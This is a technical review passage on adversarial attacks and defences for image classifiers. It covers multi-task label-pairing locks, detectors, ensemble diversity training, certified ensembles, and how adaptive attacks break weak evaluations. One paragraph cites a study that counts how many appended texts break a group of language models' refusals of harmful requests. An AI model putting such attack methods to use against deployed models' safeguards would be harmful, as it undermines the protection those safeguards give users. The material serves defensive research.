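Each entry of α is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the system draws a new α for every batch of inputs. The main label now comes from Z* instead of Z.

The addition makes the attacker's two goals conflict. Suppose the target is "dog", the main output scores dog 9 and truck 1, and the paired output scores dog 0 and truck 7. The sums are 9 for dog and 8 for truck, so the labels are "dog" and "truck" and the image passes. If the attack raises the paired output's truck score to 10, the sums become 9 for dog and 11 for truck, and the labels become "truck" and "truck", which the table doesn't accept.

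The mask interferes with the search more directly. With p = 0.3, the value used in one of the experiments, the mask removes the target's score on 70% of passes, and on those passes the gradient carries no information about how to raise it. This would also disrupt training, so the defender replaces the mask's gradient with the constant p during training.

It isn't clear how the mask affects ordinary use. If it stays on, as the description implies, then at p = 0.3 it would also erase the correct class's score on 70% of clean images. Wang and colleagues report 99.4% clean accuracy on MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with that loss, but they don't give the value of p for this result.

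The 2018 lock was deterministic. It computed a set of factors from the paired logits and multiplied the main logits by them. This was meant to lengthen the path that gradients take and to make each output's gradient depend on the other's.

### Results against transferred attacks

For the transfer tests, Wang and colleagues trained a substitute model for each dataset on the same training images as the target. They made 1,000 successful adversarial examples with each attack and sent them to three versions of the target: undefended, adversarially trained, and with the full defence. The undefended model got every example wrong. The other two scored as follows:

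| Attack | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, full defence | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.7% | 84.2% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 81.3% | 79.5% | 75.2% | 80.2% |
| DeepFool | 88.1% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| JSMA | 85.3% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 4.5% |

DeepFool moves an image step by step towards the nearest decision boundary. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, computes how strongly each pixel influences each output and changes the most influential pixels.

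Wang and colleagues describe the full defence as "on par with the standard adversarial training". Nearly all of the gain over the undefended model therefore comes from adversarial training, and the paired labels add little to accuracy. Several of the CIFAR-10 figures are higher than the defended model's 76.5% accuracy on clean images, probably because the attacks started from images that the models already classified correctly.

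The 2018 figures looked much better. The defence raised MNIST accuracy from 34.3% to 96.2% under transferred FGSM, but under Carlini-Wagner at κ = 40 it left MNIST accuracy at 12.6% and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 8.9% to 10.0%. The 2018 version did not compare the defence with adversarial training alone, and it used an FGSM step of 0.1 on MNIST, whereas the revised test used 0.3. The revised abstract still gives a best accuracy of 96.3%, the top transfer figure from 2018, although the highest figure in the revised table is 89.3%.

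Both versions report that the adversarially trained part does almost nothing against Carlini-Wagner at κ = 40, as one would expect with images so far past the boundary. However, the mean L2 size reported for these perturbations on MNIST, 32.05, can't be right, because turning a completely black image white gives only 28. Carlini-Wagner minimises the squared distance, so the table may list squares by mistake. The true figure would then be about 5.7, almost the same as for FGSM.

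### What the detector catches

The defence has to rely on comparing outputs to detect high-confidence examples. Wang and colleagues mixed 1,000 Carlini-Wagner examples with 1,000 clean images at each value of κ. On both datasets, when κ was above 30, more than 80% of the images the system rejected were adversarial (precision), and it rejected more than 70% of the adversarial images (recall). Up to 30% of these examples may therefore still get through.

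In a separate test on 10,000 clean images from each dataset, the system wrongly rejected 0.09% of the MNIST images and 3.92% of the CIFAR-10 images. At the CIFAR-10 rate, if one input in 1,000 were adversarial and the system caught 70% of those, 100,000 inputs would produce 70 correct rejections and about 3,900 false ones.

The defence appears to have a gap for κ between 10 and 30. Adversarial training kept the success rate of transferred examples below 40% for κ under 10, but it lost its effect as κ rose. The detector improves as κ rises, but exceeds the quoted levels only above 30. An attacker who can choose κ would try a value around 20, which was enough for transfer between ordinary MNIST models. The defence's strength there depends on the share of examples that change the main label and also pass the comparison, which Wang and colleagues don't report for any κ.

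They also compared their detector with two others at κ = 40, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Their detector scored 0.971 on MNIST and 0.947 on CIFAR-10. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector scored 0.976 and 0.901, and DeepFense, which checks inputs with several redundant models, scored 0.984 and 0.926. To get their AUC figures, they trained a small classifier on the paired output's probabilities, so the figures don't measure the table lookup itself.

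Collaborative multi-task training has modest drawbacks. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and fell from 78.6% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10. Processing 10,000 images took four to five times as long, but still only a few seconds.

### Results against an attacker who knows the defence

Wang and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the classifier's parameters and the defence method but not the defence's parameters. However, one passage uses "grey-box attack" for an attack by someone unaware of the defence. That matches the 2018 version, which used "grey-box" for an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence, and "nearly white-box" for one who knew both. The revision dropped the "nearly white-box" label and moved its results under "grey-box", so the grey-box figures in the two versions are for different attackers.

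In the main grey-box test, the attacker ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with the weighted sum of both goals on 100 MNIST images, for κ from 0 to 40 in steps of 5. Against the undefended model, untargeted attacks always succeeded, and targeted attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of images. Against the defended model, targeted attacks never succeeded, and untargeted attacks succeeded on 8% of images at κ = 0 and on none at higher values.

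All 36 percentages in this table are the same in both versions of the paper, although the lock works differently in each. Most of the entries are 0 or 100, so the match could be a coincidence, but the results may have been measured with the older lock. A separate experiment did test the random mask and found that, with p = 0.3, it made the Carlini-Wagner attack succeed less often on 1,000 MNIST images.

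The 0% success rates are a reason for doubt. Carlini-Wagner has no perturbation budget, so at κ = 0 it can turn a picture of a 3 into any image, including a genuine picture of an 8. The system accepts more than 99.9% of genuine MNIST images, so images that meet both of the attacker's conditions exist. A success rate of 0% therefore means that the search failed to find them. The argument is weaker at κ = 40, because the logit for 8 may not exceed the others by that much on a genuine 8.

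Wang and colleagues write that their grey-box defence "is based on the gradient masking", and that JSMA can still find adversarial examples effectively in the grey-box setting, though they give no success rate. JSMA also relies on derivatives of the network, so the lock apparently leaves usable derivatives in place and mainly obstructs attacks that follow the gradient of a loss.

### The attacks that nobody has tried

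Wang and colleagues didn't allow the grey-box attacker to change or remove the lock when computing gradients. They argue that real attackers can't alter the victim's model, but an attacker who has the parameters can run the search on a private copy and alter that. The revised lock contains no trained weights and comes after both sets of logits, so leaving it out takes very little work.

Such an attacker could look for a perturbation that gives a picture of a 3 the same two sets of logits as some genuine 8. The lock and the table depend on the image only through those logits, so the altered 3 would pass about as often as the genuine 8 does. Nobody has shown that such a perturbation is small, but the attacker could search for it using ordinary gradients. The defender already replaces the mask's gradient with a constant during training, which is the same trick as backward pass differentiable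 approximation.

Averaging over draws would also weaken the mask. At p = 0.3, the chance that the mask drops the target's score in all ten draws is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten draws per step were enough to break stochastic activation pruning.

An attacker without the parameters could train a copy of the whole defence, including its paired output, and transfer examples from it. The transfer tests used only substitutes with a single output. Earlier work gives a reason to expect that a better copy would make the attack more effective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that caught 99% of simple attacks. They defeated it completely with white-box access. Then they trained two such detectors on separate halves of the data and attacked one with access only to the other. On MNIST, even low-confidence examples transferred 84% of the time when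 the attacker knew the classifier.

The grey-box tests also did not include CIFAR-10, and none of the tests used a query attack. There appear to be no independent tests of collaborative multi-task training and no published attacks on it. The only known evidence of how it performs against adaptive attackers is therefore one experiment on 100 images, in which the attacker had to leave the lock in place.

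### Do extra tasks make a model more robust?

There is also a more general claim that a model becomes harder to attack when it learns several tasks at once, even if nothing compares the outputs. Mao and colleagues made this case in 2020, and Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, put it to a large test. The theory concerns an attacker who tries to damage all M tasks with one perturbation. Under some simplifying assumptions, the average damage is approximately

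K · √( [ 1 + (2/M) · Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ₍<ᵢ₎₎ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ) ] / M ),

where rᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the image and K depends on the budget and the tasks. If the gradients are uncorrelated, the sum vanishes and the damage is K/√M, so four tasks would halve it. If all the gradients are identical, the damage stays at K however many tasks there are.

Ghamizi and colleagues trained 935 models on combinations of 11 visual tasks, such as labelling each pixel by object type (segmentation) and estimating each point's distance (depth). The results matched the theory for perturbations limited in L2, but extra tasks gave no reliable benefit when perturbations were limited in L-infinity. With the larger encoders ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than the matching single-task model when the attacker attacked only one task.

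Changing how much each task counts in training seemed to help a great deal, until the attacks improved. These are the results for depth estimation with segmentation as the extra task. Each figure is the relative increase in error, so 5.74 means that the error grew by 574%:

| Attack | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 5.74 | 1.25 |
| Auto-PGD | 17.17 | 18.27 |
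| WGD | 12.86 | 12.66 |

WGD, their own adaptive attack, keeps rebalancing the tasks' gradients so that no single task dominates the search. The adjusted weights had mostly made the model harder to search with a fixed attack. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) likewise finds drawbacks in two common ways of adapting single-task attacks to several tasks, and balances the gradients by solving a small optimisation problem. A weighted sum like the one in the grey-box test above may therefore be a poor way to search, even without a lock.

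Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. When tasks are weighted equally, they bound the extra damage from a new task by the attacker's budget times the sum of the new task's gradient size and that of the most vulnerable existing task. Adding an easily disturbed task can therefore make the whole model worse, so the defender should add tasks that are hard to disturb. Adding such tasks usually helped even against the stronger attacks, but there were exceptions. Under Auto-PGD, a model that only located the edges where one object hides another had a relative error of 81.77, and each of the four extra tasks they tried raised it to at least 135.4. Defenders can screen combinations with little computation, because vulnerability correlated strongly with accuracy on clean images (0.98) and with the vulnerability of a smaller model (0.94).

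Collaborative multi-task training instead deliberately makes the extra output easy to disturb. This can only help through the rejection step, which Ghamizi's models didn't have. *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Defined Tasks for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Networks* (2024) also adds a rejection step based on extra tasks, keeps those tasks hidden, and reports better robustness on five datasets.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) describes a more recent, related defence that has been tested against an attacker who tries to make two models agree. Both models process the same image of a street scene. One draws labelled boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes with a matching outline and the share of outlines with a matching box. With ten boxes, eight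 outlines and six matches, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A low score marks the image as suspicious.

Clean images scored 0.91 on average. Attacking one model alone lowered the score to 0.10 or 0.06, which made the attack easy to detect. Attacking both models without coordinating the attacks gave 0.34. The adaptive attack added a term that rewards similar predictions from the two models, which raised the score to 0.52 while still ruining both models' accuracy. Even with a very high weight on this term, the detector's AUC was 0.95.

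The extra condition does seem to make this attacker's task harder. One likely reason is that two models must agree on the place and type of many objects, whereas Wang and colleagues' table requires one particular label out of ten. The attack may also have been weaker than it could be, because it increased the similarity of the models' raw proposals, which is only a proxy for the score. Chen and colleagues think a better loss is possible.

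Surprisingly, the advice is to pair models with similar architectures, because those pairs did best against attacks on a single model, with an AUC of 99.9%. The perturbation carried over from one model to the other, but the two then made different mistakes. The figures for the adaptive attack match a pair with quite different architectures, so they don't show whether similar models would still disagree if an attacker tried to make them agree.

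## Does an ensemble of different models leave fewer perturbations that work?

The two outputs in collaborative multi-task training share almost a whole network. An ensemble uses separate networks, so the perturbations that fool one member can differ more from those that fool another. When the networks are trained in the ordinary way, though, these sets of perturbations still overlap a great deal.

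### Why different models share weaknesses

Transfer would be rare if each image had only one or two directions in which a small change fooled the model. In fact there are often dozens. Near an image, a perturbation δ raises the loss by roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient. Moving straight along g is the most efficient choice, but other directions also raise the loss. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, cite a result that k perpendicular directions r₁ … rₖ, each of L2 length ε, can all satisfy

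g · rᵢ ≥ ε · ‖g‖₂ / √k,

and that no set of k directions can do better. If a step straight along the gradient would fool the model with a fifth of the budget, there is therefore room for 25 perpendicular directions that each work alone at the full budget.

They counted such directions for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using an L-infinity version of the result and stopping at 100 per image. They found more than 50 for 30% of the images. When two models each have that many weak directions, some are likely to coincide. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, call the directions that fool several members the "shared adversarial subspace", and their defence trains the members so that it shrinks.

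### What a vote can gain

Suppose that three members vote between two classes, and that a transferred perturbation fools each member with probability 0.2. The attacker needs to fool at least two. If the members fail independently, the chance is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or 10.4%. If they always fail together, it is 20%, the same as for a single model. Independence therefore roughly halves the success rate. Members that never failed on the same perturbation would do better still, because no perturbation could then win the vote.

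An attacker can make up for that by trying more candidates. With twenty independent candidates against the first ensemble, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.896²⁰ ≈ 89%. Real candidates for the same image resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. Requiring the attacker to fool all three members reduces the chance of success to 0.8% for one candidate and 15% for twenty independent ones, but the system then has to reject every clean image on which the members disagree.

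Voting can also help the attacker. If a perturbation fools each of three members with probability 0.6, and their failures are independent, it fools the majority 64.8% of the time. Independent failures therefore protect an ensemble only if each member is more likely than not to withstand the attack. It is reasonable to hope for this when the perturbation was made on a model outside the ensemble, but not in a white-box attack on all the members together.

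### Borrowing other models for training

Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training uses several models during training but produces a single classifier for use at test time. It fixes a flaw in a form of adversarial training that needs little compute because the defender makes each training example with one gradient step. This simpler training can lower the loss either by making the model robust or by curving the loss surface near the training images so that a single step produces only a weak perturbation.

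Tramèr and colleagues showed that an Inception v3 network had learned gradient masking during training, without any designer intending it. With perturbations of up to 16/256, a one-step white-box attack made the network misclassify 26.6% of images. Examples transferred from undefended networks raised this to about 36%, and a white-box attack that began with a small random step raised it to 64.8%.

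Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks that stay fixed, because the model being trained can't weaken perturbations it has no part in making. Each batch uses examples made on either the current model or one of two or three pre-trained networks. Each model was then tested on attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in training. In the worst case, an undefended Inception ResNet v2 made errors on 44.4% of images, and one with ordinary one-step adversarial training made errors on 34.5%. The model with ensemble adversarial training made errors on 27.0%, compared with 20.2% on clean images. It finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, but it still had no robustness to white-box attacks with several steps.

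The theory behind the method bounds the error against a future attacker only if that attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the ones used in training. Later attackers were much stronger, and in a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack reduced the accuracy of their most robust model to 22% at 16/255. They now consider adversarial training with multi-step attacks the best approach, including against black-box attackers.

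Transfer attacks have kept improving, but more against some defences than others. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, replacing the plain iterated gradient-sign attack with GRA raised the error rate of HGD, a defence that denoises images, from 5.9% to 73.6%. The same change raised an adversarially trained model's error rate only from 39.7% to 49.7%.

### Training the members to disagree

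Four methods train the members of an ensemble together and penalise them for being alike. They differ in what they compare.

**Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP)** compares the members' wrong answers. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, leave out the correct class, because members that disagreed about it would lose accuracy. For each image they minimise

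Σₖ CE(Fₖ) − α · H(F̄) − β · log det(MᵀM).

Fₖ is member k's list of class probabilities, CE is its cross-entropy loss, and F̄ is the average of the lists. H is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Each column of M holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the columns are all perpendicular and 0 if two of them are the same.

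For example, suppose two members both give a photograph of a dog a 0.7 probability of "dog". The first gives 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "ship", and the second does the reverse. The rescaled columns have a dot product of 0.8, so the determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the first member put its whole 0.3 on "cat" and the second put its 0.3 on "ship", the determinant would be 1. The hope is that a perturbation that makes one member classify the dog as a cat will then fail on the other. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Without it, the best solution would give all the probability to the correct class, so the members' predictions for the wrong classes could not differ.

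With three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, ADP raised accuracy under white-box projected gradient descent at ε = 0.02 from 6.6% to 30.4%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on CIFAR-10 with c = 0.1, and from 30.6% to 78.1% on MNIST with c = 1. Accuracy on clean images did not fall. Pang and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred less well between members of the ensemble, but they didn't test transfer from a substitute model outside it.

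With β set to 0, the entropy term alone gave 26.8% accuracy, so adding the determinant contributed only 3.6 points of the 30.4%. Pang and colleagues reply that the entropy term also increases diversity indirectly, by leaving members free to spread probability differently across the wrong answers. Flatter probabilities may also have made a short attack less effective.

**Gradient alignment loss (GAL)** compares the directions in which each member is weakest. Kariyappa and Qureshi add half of the following term to the members' average cross-entropy loss:

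GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a and b,

where gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the image. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The formula is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine, so training puts most pressure on the most similar pair. For three members with cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, GAL is 1.54. If all three gradients are perpendicular, it is 1.10.

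Kariyappa and Qureshi claim robustness only to transfer attacks. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data but not the parameters, and trains a substitute ensemble of five networks. These are the accuracies for five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. "CW" here means projected gradient descent on the Carlini-Wagner loss, with κ = 50:

| Target ensemble | Clean | Momentum attack, ε = 0.03 | CW, ε = 0.03 | CW, ε = 0.09 |
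|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 10.2% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 25.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 37.8% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL made an undefended ensemble much more robust. Ensemble adversarial training improved robustness more and reduced clean accuracy less, and combining the two methods produced the most robust ensemble.

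**DVERGE**, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the features that the members rely on. Non-robust features are patterns that help a model classify clean images but can be altered by a small perturbation. According to *TRS* (2021), DVERGE uses an adversarial-training objective to make the members' non-robust features more diverse. Each member in effect learns to resist perturbations that exploit the others' features, so DVERGE is closer to adversarial training than ADP or GAL are.

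### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

An attacker can still raise every model's loss with a single perturbation when the models' gradients are perpendicular. If two perpendicular gradients have the same length, a step halfway between them raises each model's loss 71% as much as an equally long step along that model's own gradient. With five perpendicular gradients, the figure is 45%. Dissimilar gradients therefore hinder a perturbation made for one member more than one made for the whole ensemble.

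Gradients also describe only the immediate surroundings of an image. If the loss surfaces curve sharply, two gradients that are perpendicular at the clean image may line up a few steps away. The fourth method, **transferability reduced smooth (TRS)** training, starts from this problem. *TRS* proves an upper bound on how often a targeted perturbation made for model F also fools model G:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ − εB · [1 + √((1 + S)/2)] − βε² ).

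Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean data, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has for the target label on any clean image. B is the greatest length of a gradient, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any image. β limits how fast the gradients can change with the image, so a smaller β means a smoother model. The budget ε is measured in the L2 norm, and the bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

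With invented values of 0.1 for the top line, 3 for ℓ and 1 for εB, the bound behaves as follows:

| Curvature term βε² | Identical gradients (S = 1) | Perpendicular gradients (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 25% |
| 1.3 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In the last row, making the gradients perpendicular gives no guarantee because the models are too rough. *TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer between smooth models with similar gradients, so smoothness alone isn't enough either. Low transfer is guaranteed only when the models are smooth and their gradients are dissimilar.

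TRS training therefore has two terms for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max over x̂ near x of ( ‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖₂ ).

The first term resembles GAL but uses the absolute value of the cosine. GAL's version rewards opposed gradients, where any change that raises one model's loss lowers the other's, and the TRS paper considers this contradictory behaviour rather than diversity. The second term looks for the point near the image where the losses are steepest and flattens them there. This resembles adversarial training, so part of any gain may come from making each model more robust rather than making the models more different. The paper reports that the smoothness term contributes slightly more than the similarity term.

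### The methods under a longer search

The TRS researchers also attacked ensembles trained with the other three methods. Their white-box results on CIFAR-10 include a version of TRS without the smoothness term:

| Attack | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | TRS, similarity term only | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, ε = 0.02 | 58.8% | 19.2% | 63.8% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| 50 steps, ε = 0.01 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
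| 50 steps, ε = 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 0.01 | 55.8% | 66.3% | 75.1% | 36.6% | 77.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 0.1 | 25.9% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 17.6% | 58.1% |

TRS without the smoothness term supports the theory. It appears more robust than full TRS against a single-step attack, but a 50-step attack with half the perturbation budget reduces its accuracy to zero.

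Under a 50-step attack, ADP's accuracy at ε = 0.02 was 0.1%, down from the 30.4% that Pang and colleagues reported. They had used ten steps of size ε/10, which reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. The two results come from separately trained ensembles, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference, but the TRS researchers also found that the accuracy of ADP and GAL dropped much lower under attacks with many steps. DVERGE and TRS stayed robust. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues also broke ADP with an adaptive attack, though the 50-step result suggests that breaking it didn't require much adaptation.

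The Carlini-Wagner figures for ADP, by contrast, hardly changed. Pang and colleagues had reported 54.9% and 25.6% for the two values of c, and the retest found 55.8% and 25.9%. This agreement is not evidence of robustness, because when c is fixed at a small value, the penalty on perturbation size dominates, and many images are still classified correctly because the attack barely alters them. On MNIST, the same test would have led a reader to choose the weaker defence. With c = 1, ADP kept 90.1% accuracy and DVERGE 79.2%, but under 50 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 0.1, ADP kept 4.5% and DVERGE 69.2%. A variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the L1 size of the perturbation, run with c = 5, left ADP with 2.2%, whereas Pang and colleagues had reported 93.4% at the same c.

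Even the best of these figures are low by the standards of adversarial training. TRS kept 15.1% accuracy at ε = 0.02 (about 5/255), while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients kept 47% at 8/255, though it was a larger network. Diversity may be more useful as an addition to adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues combined the two using ADP, accuracy at ε = 0.02 rose from 32.8% to 36.2%, but they measured this with the same ten-step attack that had made ADP alone look more robust than it was.

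TRS did better in its black-box test. The attacker made examples on undefended ensembles of three, five and eight networks, using both cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss, and had 18 attempts per image. At ε = 0.06 on CIFAR-10, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy while every other ensemble fell below 6%. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, it kept more than 85%, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE. However, the test didn't include an attacker who trained a copy of TRS and made examples on that.

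### Better substitutes and shared weaknesses

Recent work suggests that the choice of substitute can change such results a great deal. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network architectures on ImageNet both normally and adversarially. For the transfer tests, they made examples on four small architectures with a budget of 16/255 and sent them to eight larger ones. The targets' average accuracy was:

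| Substitute | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets seem safer than ordinary ones when the attacker uses an ordinary substitute, but they are easier to attack when the substitute is also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar robust features and so share a weakness. This would fit the lower bound in *TRS*, since adversarial examples should transfer well between models that are both smooth and similar.

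The finding casts doubt on black-box tests that use only undefended substitutes, including the one for TRS, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every defence. Tramèr and colleagues tested one of their ensemble-adversarially-trained networks on adversarial examples made against another and found no special vulnerability, although they had only the weaker attacks of the time and had trained with one-step examples.

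Transfer rates also don't fully measure how diverse a group of models is. If an average perturbation fools half the group, the same half may fail every time, or a different half may fail for each perturbation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) count how many perturbations of an image an attacker needs to fool every model in a chosen share of the group at least once. They divide that count by the number of models in the group, so a low score means that the models share weaknesses. Suppose one perturbation fools six models out of ten, a second fools three others, and a third fools the last. The score is 0.2 for 90% of the group and 0.3 for all of it.

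Finding the smallest set is computationally hard, so the search is greedy. It attacks all the models together, sets aside those it fools, and repeats on the rest. The result can overstate the models' diversity if an attack misses a perturbation that would have fooled more of them.

One experiment compared three groups of MNIST classifiers. In the least diverse group, only the random starting parameters differed. The second group also varied the training data and procedure, and the third varied the architecture as well. An attacker needed clearly more perturbations against the third group than against the other two at ε = 0.05, and still needed more at larger values of ε. This suggests that retraining one architecture from new random starting points is a poor way to build a diverse ensemble.

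Training the models on one teacher's outputs can undo some of that diversity. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues further trained 20 varied MNIST models on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single ResNet-18. Afterwards, the attacker needed substantially fewer perturbations to fool 85% of the group, although each model was about as hard to fool individually as before. The researchers found the same pattern in language models, where the attack adds text to a harmful request. The average number of added texts needed to break all eight models in a group fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6.

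These counts don't directly measure an ensemble's robustness. Three perturbations that each fool a different third of the models would together fool all of them, but none would fool a majority. Still, if one perturbation fools most of the models, a majority vote among them is a weak defence, and testing each model separately would not reveal the problem.

### An ensemble with a certificate

All the results so far depend on which attacks the researchers ran. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines an ensemble with a certified defence, so part of its claim holds against any attack. Each of the five members learns from images with a different level of random noise and from a teacher network's output probabilities, softened by a different temperature. Varying the noise is meant to reduce transfer between members. At test time, the system adds noise to the input and combines the members'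 probabilities. One version gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy, and another takes the geometric median, which limits the influence of a few corrupted members.

The certificate comes from randomised smoothing. The system classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label appears with probability at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 size below

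R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The system has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, CEAR with weighted voting certified 20% of images at a radius of 1. A single smoothed network certified 11%, and SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks, certified 16%. At smaller radii, the best version often used the same noise level for every member. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, that version certified 51% with median voting, while the weighted version with varied noise certified 49% and SWEEN certified 46%.

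To measure transfer, Sadig and colleagues attacked one member at a time with three of AutoAttack's four attacks and recorded how often the examples succeeded across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were:

| Ensemble | L2, ε = 0.35 | L-infinity, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| SWEEN | 45.3% | 60.1% |
| CEAR, same noise level for all members, median vote | 19.9% | 48.3% |
| CEAR, varied noise, weighted vote | 16.8% | 46.0% |

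CEAR clearly reduced transfer compared with SWEEN. The varied noise seems to account for little of the improvement, since the version without it came within about three points, although the two versions also vote differently. Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks on a single smoothed network succeeded 96.6% of the time at ε = 0.03, but those attacks were direct rather than transferred, so the figure doesn't show what the ensemble adds.

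CEAR's certificate protects only about one CIFAR-10 image in eight against the full L-infinity budget of these attacks. A change of 0.03 to every value of an image has an L2 size of about 1.66, and CEAR's best certified accuracy is 15% at a radius of 1.5 and 10% at 1.75. For the other images, the evidence is that examples made against one member fail on the ensemble more than half the time. A white-box attacker has no reason to attack one member at a time, so a stronger test would combine the gradients of all five members and average them over the noise.

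## Does it help if the members of an ensemble learn from one another?

Diversity training makes it less likely that one perturbation fools every member of an ensemble, but it doesn't ensure that the members still classifying the image correctly are confident enough to outweigh the others. Collaborative methods aim for both by choosing which members learn from an image that one of them gets wrong. DVERGE is already partly collaborative, since each member trains against perturbations that exploit the others. Newer methods differ in which member learns from the failure. Nearly all of them build on adversarial training, and the results below are for CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise.

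### Learn the example or step aside

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) proposed the crossing collaborative ensemble. When a system averages the probabilities of two members, the average is correct if both members are. If only one is correct, the outcome depends on how confident each of them is. For example, member 1 might give an altered photograph of a cat 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". If member 2 gives 0.1 and 0.9, "dog" wins with an average of 0.65. If member 2 gives 0.5 to each, "cat" wins with 0.55. A member that would otherwise be wrong can therefore help by spreading its probability evenly.

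Training uses this fact. Member 1 always learns the correct label of an adversarial example x₁ made against it. On the same example, member 2 minimises

p · CE(f₂(x₁), y) − (1 − p) · H(f₂(x₁)),

where p is the probability that member 2 gives to the correct label, CE is the cross-entropy loss and H is entropy. When p is high, member 2 mostly learns the label as well, which Bui and colleagues call promoting robustness. When p is low, training mostly flattens member 2's probabilities, which they call demoting it. Examples made against member 2 work the same way with the roles reversed.

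These are the accuracies at a budget of 8/255. All the models use adversarial training:

| Network and attack | One model | Three, attacked and trained as one | Three, ADP | Three, crossing collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, projected gradient descent | 41.4% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 48.6% |
| ResNet, AutoAttack | 16.1% | 18.4% | 17.6% | 20.8% |
| Plain convolutional network, projected gradient descent | 38.0% | 40.8% | 43.9% | 46.8% |
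| Plain convolutional network, AutoAttack | 25.1% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

The collaborative ensemble comes first in every row. However, AutoAttack was run on only 1,000 images, which gives each figure a standard error of more than a point, so the lead among the ResNets is uncertain. Even the single ResNet scored 25 points lower under AutoAttack than under projected gradient descent, whereas the adversarially trained model from 2018 scored about 3 points lower. Projected gradient descent was evidently a poor guide to the robustness of these ResNets.

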